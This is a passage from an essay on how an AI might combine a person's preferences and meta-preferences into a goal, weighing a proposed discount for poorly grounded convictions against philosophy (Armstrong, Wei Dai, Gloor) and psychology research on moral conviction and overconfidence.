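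One of Armstrong's examples shows why such an extension might be useful. He imagines someone who has not thought hard about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. This person has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. They also care about equality and have picked up ideas of good and bad societies from history, books and films. Their only relevant meta-preference is for simple theories.

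The AI predicts how Armstrong's imaginary person would react to some well-known arguments. The mere addition argument starts with a small and very happy population. Adding people whose lives are barely worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not seem to make things worse. Evening out everybody's well-being while raising the total then seems to make things better. Repeating these steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living, and this is supposed to be better than the original population. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. In the "very repugnant" version, the enormous population also includes many people whose lives are terrible. The imaginary person accepts the logic of the mere addition argument but dislikes both conclusions.

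The AI gives total utilitarianism some extra weight because this person likes simple theories and finds the argument convincing. The stronger his egalitarian preferences are, the less extra weight it gives, since an egalitarian would not accept the argument. The final goal is the sum of total well-being, equality and a third part, based on his examples, that mainly gives priority to people who are badly off. The three parts have similar weights, so the AI avoids worlds that do very well on one and terribly on the others.

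Armstrong does not reduce the weight of this person's taste for simplicity, even though the person has barely thought about the subject. This does little harm here, because his other preferences are strong enough to balance it. But in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong describes people who prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture that is 99.99 percent total utilitarianism and 0.01 percent something else. If a beginner felt that way, a taste for simplicity could remove equality from his goal entirely. Armstrong also thinks the mere addition argument sounds persuasive even to people who should reject it, given their other preferences, which is a good reason to be careful with a conviction someone forms on first hearing it.

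The penalty for unfamiliar situations would not solve this problem. Nobody has experience of a population of trillions, so the AI would discount the person's dislike of the repugnant conclusion as well as the total utilitarianism that leads to it. It would need to discount his taste for simplicity in particular, because he had not yet seen what it implied.

### Whether a discount serves Leo by his own lights

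Even if the premises are true, the discount may not leave Leo better off. In that case, his conviction does threaten much that he cares about, and it gets some of its weight from a certainty that should count for little. But the conviction is also his, and he would probably be furious to learn that an AI had decided to take it half as seriously as he does.

Armstrong discussed a more general form of this reaction in 2018. Many people would reject any account of their values simply because it came from an AI. He thought that if a person objected equally to every result, the AI might as well ignore the objection. If they objected more to some results than to others, it could count that against those results. Leo would object much more to a goal with the discount than to one without it, so the AI should give his anger some weight.

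The reply is that Leo's own values also include his love of music and his friends. The discount keeps one of his views from settling the matter alone. It still gives that view most of the weight, but leaves him something to return to. If the conviction turns out to be right, he will have given the river fewer evenings than he should have, but if it is wrong, the discount may have saved friendships that he could not easily rebuild. This is a fairly strong argument in Leo's case, but it depends on his old preferences being worth keeping.

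### The same discount applied to contempt

Marta's parents raised her to despise a minority in her town, and her contempt for them has a weight of 0.6. After seeing a film about the group, she firmly wants to stop despising them. She has hardly met any of them, cannot explain what changed her mind, and expects this wish to be gone by the weekend. The wish is a meta-preference with a weight of 0.9 and an endorsement of −1 for the contempt.

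Without a discount, the weight on Marta's contempt falls to zero. With g at 0.5, the weight is 0.15, the same as for Leo's music. Marta wants to be rid of the contempt, but the AI would keep some of it because she is naive about how to change.

The discount therefore favours whatever a person already happens to value, even when the change they want is harmless. Armstrong's agenda mentions people who are afraid of flying and don't want to be. Most of them know little about aircraft and less about how phobias work, but that is hardly a reason for an AI to preserve their fear.

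Designers could tell the AI that contempt is bad and music is good, but then it would be judging the values rather than how well grounded they are. The AI could also remove contempt that rests on false beliefs about the group, as Armstrong's synthesis is meant to do. But some of Marta's contempt may not rest on beliefs at all. She might learn that everything her parents told her was false and still feel uneasy when a family from the minority moves in next door.

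Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that many existing values are poorly grounded too. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the idea with someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill, because it shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, which may have had nothing to do with what is morally true.

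Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for one's own species. Dale and Saad also cite de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not concern for everyone's good. If they are right, Leo's love of comfort may be worse grounded than his concern for a river that thousands of people drink from.

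As Dale and Saad acknowledge, debunking arguments are extremely controversial. Critics say they would also undermine many other beliefs, and it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what people believe. Debunking arguments are also less of a threat if morality depends on people's attitudes. Nobody would try to debunk a rule of etiquette by pointing out that different ancestors would have had different manners. And if evolution makes all values equally suspect, it gives the AI no reason to favor either Leo's old preferences or his new one.

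The case against Marta's contempt does not depend on evolution. Her parents would have taught her to despise these people no matter what the people were like, so their teaching was much like the pill. Her contempt is old and strong, but neither fact shows it is well grounded.

An AI could treat Leo and Marta differently if it also judged how well grounded their existing preferences were. Let h be a second factor, which multiplies the starting weight of the ordinary preference:

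w\*(p) = max(0, h·w(p) + g·w(m)·e(m,p))

Leo has played music for years and knows what it gives him, so h could be 1 for his music, and that preference would keep its 0.15. Marta's contempt came from her parents and she has never tested it, so h might be 0.5. Her contempt would then start at 0.3, and the AI would erase it by subtracting 0.45. If g and h are equal, the discount can't save a preference that the meta-preference would otherwise erase. It can save one only if the AI has reason to think that the new view is worse grounded than the old preference.

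This version is fairer to people who want to change, but harder for the AI to apply. The AI would have to assess a few unusual convictions and also everything they might affect. That could include friendships, and most people could not explain well why they like their friends.

### Wei Dai's argument about overconfidence

To compare old and new values in this way, designers need to know what makes a value well grounded. Dai argues in *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* that people, including AI researchers, are far too confident about such philosophical questions.

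He compares philosophy with cryptography. As an intern at a large software company, he had to break a random number generator designed by someone in another department. He had no experience with that kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found an attack. Cryptographers have had so many experiences like this that they warn everyone against relying on home-made encryption. Philosophers can rarely show so clearly that an idea is broken. If a critic points out that a theory has a strange implication, its supporters can accept the implication. Philosophy also has no set of well-tested theories that everyone can fall back on.

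Dai therefore offers more general reasons for doubt. Many people hold strong philosophical views that are incompatible with each other, which means many of these people must be wrong. Someone who might turn out to be any one of them would want all of them to be less confident. Dai adds in the comments that people have explored little of the vast space of possible ideas and arguments. He warns against building highly consequential systems that depend on new theories, though he does not object to the theories themselves.

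Dai's argument supports the premise that certainty is weak evidence, but it applies only partly to Leo. Dai is writing about questions that probably have objective answers, and he allows that questions about what to value might not. If Leo has a theory that only impartial goals are real values, the argument applies directly to that theory. It applies less to his decision to devote himself to the river.

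In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai goes further, writing that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. An AI that accepted this would give almost everyone a low g. The discount would no longer distinguish Leo from the smoker who wants to quit, and it would weaken everyone's attempts to change.

Several readers of Dai's post disagreed with him, and one predicted that people who took his advice would just go along with those around them. A discount could have the same effect, because people get many of their existing preferences from those around them. In the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham supported equal rights for women and argued in an unpublished essay for decriminalising homosexual acts. He had thought about these questions far more than most of his contemporaries, but an AI that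 took widespread disagreement as a sign of poor grounding would have discounted his views.

Another reader pointed out that many people believe the ethics they were taught as children. They may have good reason to doubt their own theories, but that doesn't make the inherited ethics any better. Someone else had seen people be overconfident about ordinary moral intuitions at least as often as about bold theories. Both comments fit Marta, whose parents were as confident as any philosopher.

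The most detailed reply denied that disagreement should make people less confident. It argued that when two people have conflicting intuitions, one should ask what caused each intuition and decide which to trust. It cast doubt on the feeling that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, because societies reward people for having strong moral beliefs. An AI could use the same method and set g according to where a view came from instead of how many people reject it. But a moral realist would dispute this account of where the feeling came from, so the method would shift some disagreements to the question of where views come from without resolving them.

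### Lukas Gloor's defence of convictions

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, thinks people sometimes have good reason to form convictions before they have finished reflecting. He uses "conviction" to mean an opinion that someone protects against later change. Leo has one, and so does the teenager who vows never to become like her parents.

Like Carlsmith, Gloor argues that reflection alone cannot settle a person's values, because the result may depend on how the person reflects. He adds that someone who stays open to everything may never reach a conclusion, and that no single time to commit is right for everyone.

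Gloor compares morality with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different bodies, and there is no fact about which of them is fitter. A woman can devote herself to marathons while knowing that sprinters have made another reasonable choice. Their disagreement should trouble her only if it is evidence that she has made a mistake. Similarly, he thinks a campaigner can dedicate her life to a cause without believing that every thoughtful person would do the same.

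This objection is strong against any discount based on certainty alone, but weaker against a discount for people who do not know their options. Gloor says that someone with an incomplete grasp of the alternatives should clearly keep an open mind, and that hardly anyone should be completely closed or completely open. Leo is three weeks into his campaign and has seen very little of what he is choosing between. A woman who has worked on the same river for twenty years, and has lost and made friends over it, may be just as certain as he is. An AI that followed Gloor would give her conviction full weight, even if she could not defend it against a philosopher.

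### Whether the discount is the designers' own conviction

A designer who sets g below 1 thinks people should let their values change less when they are confident but do not understand the change. That is itself a meta-preference, and it applies to everyone who uses the AI. The designer may hold it firmly and have good arguments for it, but nobody has lived in a society where an AI discounts people's views this way, so by the standard applied to Leo, the designer's confidence should be discounted too.

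Suppose the designer takes this seriously. She thinks g should be 0.5 for Leo, but she trusts her own judgement only halfway, so she settles on 0.75, midway between 0.5 and no discount. Because of her caution, the AI now subtracts 0.675 from each of his preferences, which leaves his friends with a weight of 0.125 and his music with zero.

It is also unclear why modesty should move g towards 1. It does so here only because the designer treats Armstrong's original rule as the default. A designer who thought an AI should normally leave people's values as they are would use 0 as the default, and the same modesty would lead her to lower g from 0.5 to 0.25. Leaving g out is also a decision, since it gives a view someone formed last month as much influence as one they have tested for half their life.

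Dai advises looking for designs that give an acceptable result on every plausible theory of what values are, and telling non-experts plainly if there are none. Waiting for philosophers to agree is unlikely to help in time. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving metaphilosophy, the question of how philosophical reasoning works, may take at least several decades. In Leo's case, a moderate discount might be acceptable on most theories. In Marta's case, a moral realist would object that the AI had preserved an error, and an anti-realist that it had overridden her choice.

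Designers could also let people decide for themselves. Armstrong's agenda distinguishes the designers' views on how to combine a person's preferences from that person's own views. He says that designers should either let the person's views change the procedure or recognise that they are overriding them. Overriding may be unavoidable, he adds, because most people have not thought deeply about how an AI should combine their preferences. Before he joined the campaign, Leo might have welcomed an AI that was cautious about his sudden enthusiasms, in which case the discount would be partly his own rule.

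Now that Leo has joined, he might reject the discount. He has not studied the question, so an AI that applied g to all his meta-preferences would discount his objection. Anyone who opposed the discount without first becoming an expert on it would lose some say over whether to adopt it. To avoid this, designers would have to exempt objections to the discount, and count Leo's at full weight even though it is as confident and as poorly informed as his view about the river.

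## Moral conviction: what strong moral certainty does and does not show

Leo is certain that he should care only about the river, and he sees this as a question of right and wrong, not taste. Psychologists would probably call his view a moral conviction, which *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a person's belief that an attitude reflects their core feelings or beliefs about fundamental issues of right and wrong.

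Researchers contrast moral convictions with preferences and conventions. Preferences are matters of taste, and people easily tolerate others who don't share them. Conventions are rules that apply only within a group. Americans, for example, think it is wrong to drive on the left at home but acceptable in Britain. People think their moral convictions apply everywhere.

The same opinion can belong to any of these types. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) gives the example of people who want marijuana to be legal. One enjoys using it and probably wouldn't end a friendship over the issue. Another is in favour because many states have already legalised it. Someone with a moral conviction about legalisation will be more confident of being correct and less tolerant of people who disagree. Meta-preferences can vary in the same way. A woman might want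 to care less about status because she finds the competition tiresome, because her friends all look down on it, or because she thinks vanity is wrong.

Researchers therefore have to ask people which of their attitudes are moral. Skitka and colleagues criticise a study of the 2004 American presidential election for assuming, without asking voters, that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues and that the Iraq war and the economy were not. Ryan (2014) did ask people, in *No Compromise*, and found that some see even Social Security reform as a moral issue.

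### How researchers measure moral conviction

The usual measure of moral conviction is a short questionnaire about a named issue. People rate three items from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"): how much their feelings about the issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", how far those feelings rest on basic questions of right and wrong, and how far they rest on moral principles. Some studies use only the first item or the first two.

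This method assumes that people can tell which of their attitudes are moral, and that moral conviction comes in degrees. To support the first assumption, Skitka and colleagues cite evidence that children as young as 39 months reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. People also answer the different items consistently. In the studies that *Moral and religious convictions* brings together, consistency ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 on the usual measure, which has a maximum of 1.

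But none of the items covers what people know about the issue, why they hold their view, or what would change their mind. A hydrologist who has studied Leo's river for a decade and someone who heard a rumour about it yesterday could both score 5 on every item.

Moral conviction is also different from certainty (how sure people are), importance (how much they care) and extremity (how strongly they support or oppose something). A man can be certain that he hates coriander without thinking that people who like it are wicked. An accountant may care a great deal about simpler tax forms but see them only as a convenience. Some researchers have substituted importance for moral conviction, but Skitka and colleagues advise against this, because moral conviction and measures of attitude strength sometimes relate to other variables in opposite directions. Many studies therefore measure several of these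 and check whether moral conviction predicts anything that the others do not.

### What people with moral convictions think and do

People tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis that pools three studies covering 21 issues. Moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as true for everyone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are substantial, but differences in moral conviction account for only about a quarter of the differences in how objective people think their views are. The correlations also don't show whether the views are true, and people on both sides of the abortion debate can feel that they are stating a fact.

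Moral conviction also makes people less willing to defer to authorities. *Gut Reactions* surveyed a representative sample of 727 American adults on whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision about physician-assisted suicide. Those with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted it less, although the effect was small. People who were more religious trusted it more.

In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of states to decide whether to legalise assisted suicide. Skitka's team found that the strength of people's moral convictions predicted whether they thought the ruling was fair, and whether they accepted it, better than their earlier views of the Court's legitimacy did. Opponents of assisted suicide with strong convictions thought the ruling was unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it was fair and binding.

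In other experiments, people with strong moral convictions cared less about how an outcome came about. In one, participants read about the death of a criminal defendant. Those convinced of his guilt thought his death was equally fair whether he was executed after a proper trial or killed by vigilantes before the trial. In another, people who had just read about a legal decision that went against their convictions were more likely to steal the pen the experimenters had lent them.

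People with strong moral convictions also resist peer pressure. Novak and Skitka describe an experiment in which students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists and later joined an online discussion. Each student gave an opinion last, after every other supposed member of the group had taken a different position. Students with stronger moral convictions were less likely to give way, even when the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

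People with strong moral convictions are also less willing to compromise. Ryan found that they oppose political compromises, punish politicians who make them, and give up money to stop a group they dislike from gaining. He also found that people can feel intensely about an issue in other ways and still accept a compromise. In other studies, people sat farther away from someone who disagreed with them on an issue they saw as moral.

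A meta-analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote or take part in activism. The effect was equally strong on the left and the right.

Nearly all this research is about politics, and Skitka and colleagues say it is still unclear whether moral convictions work the same way elsewhere. Leo's view about the river is similar to the convictions researchers have studied. The man with the videos is convinced that he should outgrow his friends, and that conviction is much less like the ones studied.

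### Dogmatists and reformers

Some psychologists see these findings mainly as a warning. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, argue that once people see an issue as moral, they are more likely to treat their view as absolute, avoid information that might correct it, and become dogmatic, whether or not they are right. For example, they cite seven experiments in France in which 3,570 people evaluated reports of research on hiring discrimination in universities. People with a stronger moral commitment to gender equality found research that reported discrimination more convincing, and were more likely to conclude that women faced discrimination when the evidence they had read contradicted this.

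The evidence that moral conviction makes people avoid information is weaker. Decety and colleagues cite a study in which dogmatic people were less willing to pay for information that would have helped them with a simple visual task. But dogmatism is not the same as moral conviction, and Decety and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether people avoid information more when it challenges a moral conviction.

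Moral conviction can also protect people. Novak and Skitka describe its implications as both reassuring and potentially terrifying, because someone who won't obey a court may also refuse to obey a tyrant. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about the crisis did more to help refugees, for example by working in shelters and collecting donations. Cao (2026) points out in *The Role of Moral Conviction in Neural, Attentional, and Metacognitive Processes* that people who benefit from an unfair system may have little reason to change it unless they think it is morally wrong. Decety and colleagues say that moral convictions are not inherently harmful.

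In the torture experiment, students who held out against the group may look brave if they opposed torture and stubborn if they supported it. In either case, their refusal to give way doesn't show how much they knew about interrogation. An AI that treated such refusals as a sign of poor grounding would discount reformers like Bentham along with fanatics.

An AI that discounted moral convictions would also interfere with something people see as part of themselves. In three studies of 300 to 364 people each, Novak and Skitka asked whether people's attitudes expressed who they were as individuals or as members of a group. In both the United States and India, only the link to individual identity independently predicted moral conviction. Armstrong was reluctant to let meta-preferences erase preferences that make up a person's identity, and the same concern applies when an AI would weaken a conviction.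 But a view can be central to someone's identity and still be badly mistaken.

### How convictions form and fade

Moralisation is the process by which an attitude gains moral conviction. Sixty years ago, for example, smoking was mostly a matter of taste, but many more people now see it as a moral issue.

Strong emotion can moralise an attitude quickly. In one experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, participants saw pictures of aborted foetuses, disgusting pictures unrelated to abortion, or pictures of things like office furniture. Only the pictures of foetuses strengthened moral convictions about abortion, and only when participants saw them long enough to recognise them. A follow-up study found that the increase came from disgust, not from a change in how harmful people thought abortion was.

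Moralisation can also involve more thought. Another team followed students through a psychology course that emphasised animal welfare, and showed people from the wider community a series of videos about animal suffering in meat production. Participants who came to see eating meat as a moral issue felt more disgust and guilt, but also recognised more harm and connected eating meat to moral beliefs they already had, such as the belief that killing is wrong. Some participants reacted against the message and came to see eating meat as less of a moral issue.

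Skitka and colleagues suggest that these results differ because people already viewed the two topics differently. Most Americans already see abortion as a moral issue, so a vivid picture can be enough to strengthen their convictions. Most see eating meat as a matter of taste or custom, so they first need a reason to see it as a moral issue.

An AI could detect moralisation by asking the same questions more than once. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* did this in the Netherlands for the dispute over Zwarte Piet, a figure in the St Nicholas celebrations who is traditionally played in blackface. The researchers measured people's moral conviction before and after they read statements from a group involved in the dispute, and counted any increase as moralisation. If Leo's score had risen from 2 to 5 in three weeks, an AI would know that his conviction was new. It would still have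 to ask whether he had read reports on water quality or seen one upsetting photograph of dead fish.

Researchers know less about how convictions fade. According to Skitka and colleagues, people with moral convictions tend to resist practical arguments about costs and benefits but are more open to moral arguments for the other side. Convictions may also weaken when they conflict with people's financial interests, though the evidence is mixed. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions in Predicting Attitudes* cites research in which people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices were willing to pay more for their shopping.

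This matters for Armstrong's idea of weighting a view by how strongly a person would hold it in the future. If Leo's conviction faded because campaigning had become expensive, that would not show the conviction was poorly grounded, just as the teenager's mortgage would not show that her vow was poorly grounded.

### Whether people with strong convictions know less

People could resist evidence without being ignorant, so direct evidence about their knowledge is useful. Decety and colleagues cite a study in the United States, France and Germany in which the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food knew the least science. But that study looked at how extreme people's opposition was, and an extreme opponent may worry about his health without seeing the issue as moral. *The Public's Compass* found that moral convictions guide people's political attitudes independently of their political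 sophistication, which suggests that both informed and uninformed voters can hold strong convictions.

Cao tested the relationship between moral conviction and factual accuracy more directly. She asked 140 American adults what they thought about topics ranging from capital punishment to binge-watching television, and how strong their moral convictions were about each. They then answered 200 two-choice factual questions. On every topic, the correct answers favoured each side equally often, so everyone faced facts that suited their views and facts that didn't.

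When the truth contradicted people's views, they were less accurate on topics they saw as more moral. Their odds of answering correctly fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation increase in moral conviction, where a standard deviation is how much a person's conviction typically varies between topics. Someone who would otherwise get 60 percent of these questions right would get about 58 percent right. When the truth agreed with their views, people were slightly more accurate on topics they saw as more moral.

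People's accuracy depended much more on whether the truth suited their views than on how strongly they saw the topic as a moral issue. At an average level of moral conviction, someone who got 60 percent of the unwelcome facts right would get about 71 percent of the welcome ones right. Moral conviction made this bias somewhat stronger. It also made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

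Cao did not preregister the study, and the questions on moral topics may have been harder, although her analysis partly allowed for this. Because she compared each person's answers across topics, her results suggest that people are slightly less accurate about unwelcome facts on the topics they moralise, not that people with strong convictions know less than others.

*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) found that Americans rate scientific evidence and expert advice more highly when it supports their views, and that this bias is strongest for attitudes they hold with strong moral conviction. Ryan found that people with moral convictions were particularly resistant to information that challenged them. But *The Role of Moral Conviction in Shaping Public Attitudes About Science*, which covered climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food and gene editing, found that evidence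 could still persuade such people, even though they were more critical of it. These findings are compatible because people can be harder to persuade than others but still be open to persuasion.

### How moral conviction could distort the weights

A high score for moral conviction is not a good enough reason for an AI to lower g, the discount on poorly grounded meta-preferences. Leo and the woman who has worked on the same river for twenty years might both score 5, although her view is much better grounded. The loss of accuracy that Cao found is also far too small to justify halving a view's weight. The AI would do better to check whether Leo had overlooked facts that didn't suit him.

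Discounting moral conviction would also favour tastes over principles. Leo doesn't see his liking for a warm flat as a moral issue, so the AI would leave it alone but give less weight to his concern for the river. Marta probably sees her wish to stop despising her neighbours as a moral issue, so the AI would make it harder for her to change.

But moral conviction could cause problems earlier, when the AI estimates how much weight to give each view. If it judges this by how strongly people react, it could easily overestimate how much people with moral convictions care about the issue, because they get angry, refuse to compromise and turn down money.

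Suppose the AI asks Leo how much money he would want for giving up an activity for a month. He would give up music for £300, but no amount would make him stop campaigning. He may refuse because he thinks it is wrong to take money for abandoning a principle. That wouldn't show how much of his life he wants to spend on the campaign, so the AI might be mistaken if it gave the campaign the highest possible weight because of his refusal. Similarly, a man might refuse to sell his vote for £1,000 but stay at home on election day because it is raining.

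The AI could deal with this by correcting its estimate of the weight without changing g. If Leo's conviction seemed to weigh 0.9 based on his refusals, but 0.7 based on how he chose to spend his free evenings, the AI might use 0.7. With no discount, his old friends would then keep a weight of 0.1 instead of falling to zero, though music and comfort would still fall to zero. The AI should make the same correction for the woman with twenty years' experience if her refusals also made her conviction look heavier than it was, because the correction doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

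Nobody has measured how large such a correction should be, and it could go too far. Leo may have few free evenings because of his job, or he may care deeply about the river but struggle to motivate himself. His refusal to take money is also a real preference, even if it is a poor measure of how much he wants to campaign. The AI could include it in his goal separately, as a wish not to be paid to give up his principles.

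## Overconfidence: how far certainty tracks knowledge

Leo is sure that the campaign will save the river within two years, that he won't miss playing music, and that the river should matter more to him than his friends do. Psychologists who study overconfidence compare how sure people are with how often they are right. They could make this comparison for only some of Leo's beliefs.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

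*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three mistakes that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. Suppose Ines gets six answers right on a ten-question quiz. Thinking she got eight right is overestimation. Thinking she beat most of her class when half of them beat her is overplacement. Being too sure that her beliefs are accurate is overprecision.

People can be too sure even of a modest belief. Suppose every student in a class is 90 percent sure of having scored below five on a test, but 20 percent of them scored above five. As a group, the students were too sure that they had done poorly.

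These mistakes do not always go together. According to *The trouble with overconfidence*, people overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks but wrongly think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own performance but wrongly think they beat others. Living without friends is difficult for most people. If the same pattern holds there, the man with the videos could overestimate how well he would cope and still say that others would cope better, so an AI would be wrong to take his modesty as a sign of good judgement.

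*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* calls overprecision the most durable and least understood kind of overconfidence. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025) describes early studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time. The true value fell outside them much more often than that.

Researchers can also detect overprecision without asking people how sure they are. A caterer who loses more by running out of food than by having leftovers should order extra, and more of it the less sure she is about the number of guests. *A Behavioral Demonstration* gave people a similar task, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. They adjusted their guesses less than they should have, given what they knew. An AI that observes people's behavior could check whether they adjust too little.

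### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose Ines says she is 90 percent sure of each of her ten answers, and six are right. Her accuracy is 60 percent, so she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) uses this difference between average confidence and accuracy, called the bias index, to measure overconfidence about medical diagnoses. The index does not separate two mistakes that Moore and Healy distinguish, overestimating one's score and being too sure of one's answers. Ines makes both, because someone who is 90 percent sure of each of ten answers should expect about nine to be right.

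Ten answers is a small sample, but someone who is right 90 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure would get six or fewer right in only about one in 80 such quizzes. A score of eight would have been very weak evidence that Ines was overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

*Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026) scored the calibration of each of 2,022 people on nine statements about agriculture. It found that 51.7 percent were overconfident, about 29 percent were underconfident, and nearly a fifth were within five points of perfect calibration. But with nine statements, one more wrong answer lowers a person's accuracy by 11 points, which is enough to move them from well calibrated to overconfident, so the survey is better evidence about the group than about any individual.

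### Knowing when one is wrong

Calibration compares averages, so it can miss whether someone is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Ines said 90 percent every time, so her confidence gives no clue to which four answers are wrong. Her brother Rui also gets six right, but he is 95 percent sure of his right answers and 75 percent sure of his wrong ones. His average confidence, 87 percent, is nearly as excessive as hers, but it is still useful to know how sure he is of each answer, because people can learn to doubt him when he sounds less sure.

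Rui has better metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. A third person who said 60 percent every time and got six out of ten right would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity.

To measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, researchers often show people two patches of dots, ask which contains more, and ask how confident they are. The task has a right answer and requires no knowledge, and researchers can set the difficulty for each person. From many such judgements, they calculate d′, which measures how well the person can tell the patches apart. They also calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings if those ratings made full use of the information behind the answers. Meta-d′ does not depend on whether someone generally gives high or low ratings.

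Because people who see the dots better also tend to get a higher meta-d′, researchers often divide one by the other:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

Someone with a d′ of 1.2 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.75. Roughly, their confidence reflects only part of the information they used to answer.

### Radical views and flickering dots

People with radical political views often seem overconfident, but this could mean that they are too sure of everything or that they are bad at noticing their mistakes. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) tried to separate these explanations in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*. They asked 381 Americans online to judge which of two flickering squares had more dots, and then repeated the study with another 417. Each person made 60 judgements and rated their confidence in each one. The researchers set the difficulty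 so that people would get about 71 percent right, and paid them more for accurate confidence ratings. They also used questionnaires to measure how authoritarian people were and how dogmatic and intolerant they were about politics.

More dogmatic people judged the dots as accurately as others and were not significantly more overconfident on average. But their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The standardised effect was −0.12 in the first sample and −0.13 in the second, where 0 would mean no relationship. The relationship with authoritarianism was weaker and not statistically significant in either sample.

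In another task, people saw more dots after they had chosen, and only then rated their confidence. The new dots raised dogmatic people's confidence in correct choices about as much as everyone else's, but lowered their confidence in wrong choices by less. The model that best fitted these differences was one in which choosing an option made people surer of it.

Loyalty to a cause cannot easily explain this result, because hardly anyone has a political stake in a square of dots. It suggests that some people who cling to political views have more general difficulty recognising mistakes. But dogmatism and metacognitive sensitivity shared only about 1 percent of their variation. Rollwage and colleagues think that a test closer to political reasoning might show a stronger link. They also point out that resisting new information can be sensible if there is reason to distrust it.

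Geiser (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between meta-Cognition and Political Extremism*, had 57 people judge the direction of moving dots. The more extreme group was less accurate and more confident than the moderates, but did not have lower metacognitive efficiency. This looks like ordinary overconfidence, which Rollwage's team did not find among dogmatic people. However, Geiser could easily have missed an effect of the size that Rollwage's team reported, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.12 takes more than 500 people.

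### From dots to moral questions

Other researchers have used dot tasks to study moral conviction. Decety and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yoder and Decety in which people with poor metacognitive sensitivity were particularly unlikely to be swayed by majority opinion when they held a view with moral conviction. They also cite research in which people with lower sensitivity were less likely to correct inaccurate beliefs about climate change after seeing new evidence. The climate result bears more directly on whether a view is well grounded, because it can be reasonable to ignore a majority but usually isn't reasonable to keep an inaccurate belief despite good evidence.

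Cao and her colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided which of two groups of protesters they supported more. Among the 38 who had also done the dot task, those with poorer sensitivity had stronger brain responses to issues they saw as moral, though a strong response does not mean that someone made an error. The correlation was −0.38, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between −0.07 and −0.62.

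It is unclear why strong convictions and poor metacognition go together. Decety and colleagues suggest that strong convictions may make people less reflective, that poor metacognition may lead to rigid convictions, or that each may reinforce the other. Something else could also cause both.

The dot task would be useful to an AI only if people who know when they are right about dots also know when they are right about moral topics. Cao tested this with the people who answered her factual questions and found no significant correlation between their metacognitive efficiency on dots and on facts about highly moralised topics. Even between facts about highly moralised and less moralised topics, the correlation was only 0.18. Cao warns that the tasks differed in difficulty, which can distort such comparisons, and other researchers have found that efficiency carries over between some kinds of task.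 But on present evidence, an AI that tested Leo with dots would probably learn very little about how far to trust him on the river.

On the factual questions, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones by 0.44 of a standard deviation when the truth suited their views, but by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. Stronger moral conviction reduced that difference further. Leo's confidence is therefore likely to be least reliable on the facts that count against his campaign.

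### Feeling well informed

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how well they understood genetically modified food, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The most extreme opponents knew the least science but rated their understanding highest. The pattern was similar for gene therapy but did not appear for climate change.

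Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*. Their five studies covered seven issues on which scientists largely agree, as well as attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines, masks and social distancing. Overall, the people most opposed to the scientific consensus again knew the least and thought they knew the most.

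These results come closest to the confident ignorance that worried Wei Dai, because they concern people who know unusually little but are unusually sure of their knowledge. But they do not show that ignorance causes opposition to genetically modified food. Decety and colleagues conclude from the 2019 study that fear and a lack of education lie behind this opposition, but a correlation cannot establish that. A farmer might oppose such crops because he objects to companies owning patents on seeds, and a genetics quiz would not test that reason.

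People can also feel better or worse informed without any change in what they know. In *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media*, Frauhammer and Neubaum (2023) showed 1,258 people in Germany a post about either a motorway speed limit or keeping nuclear power plants open for longer. Each participant also saw six comments below the post, which either all agreed or all disagreed with their own opinion. The comments on each side were similar in length and wording, so neither set should have taught people more. Yet those who read agreeing comments rated their knowledge about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

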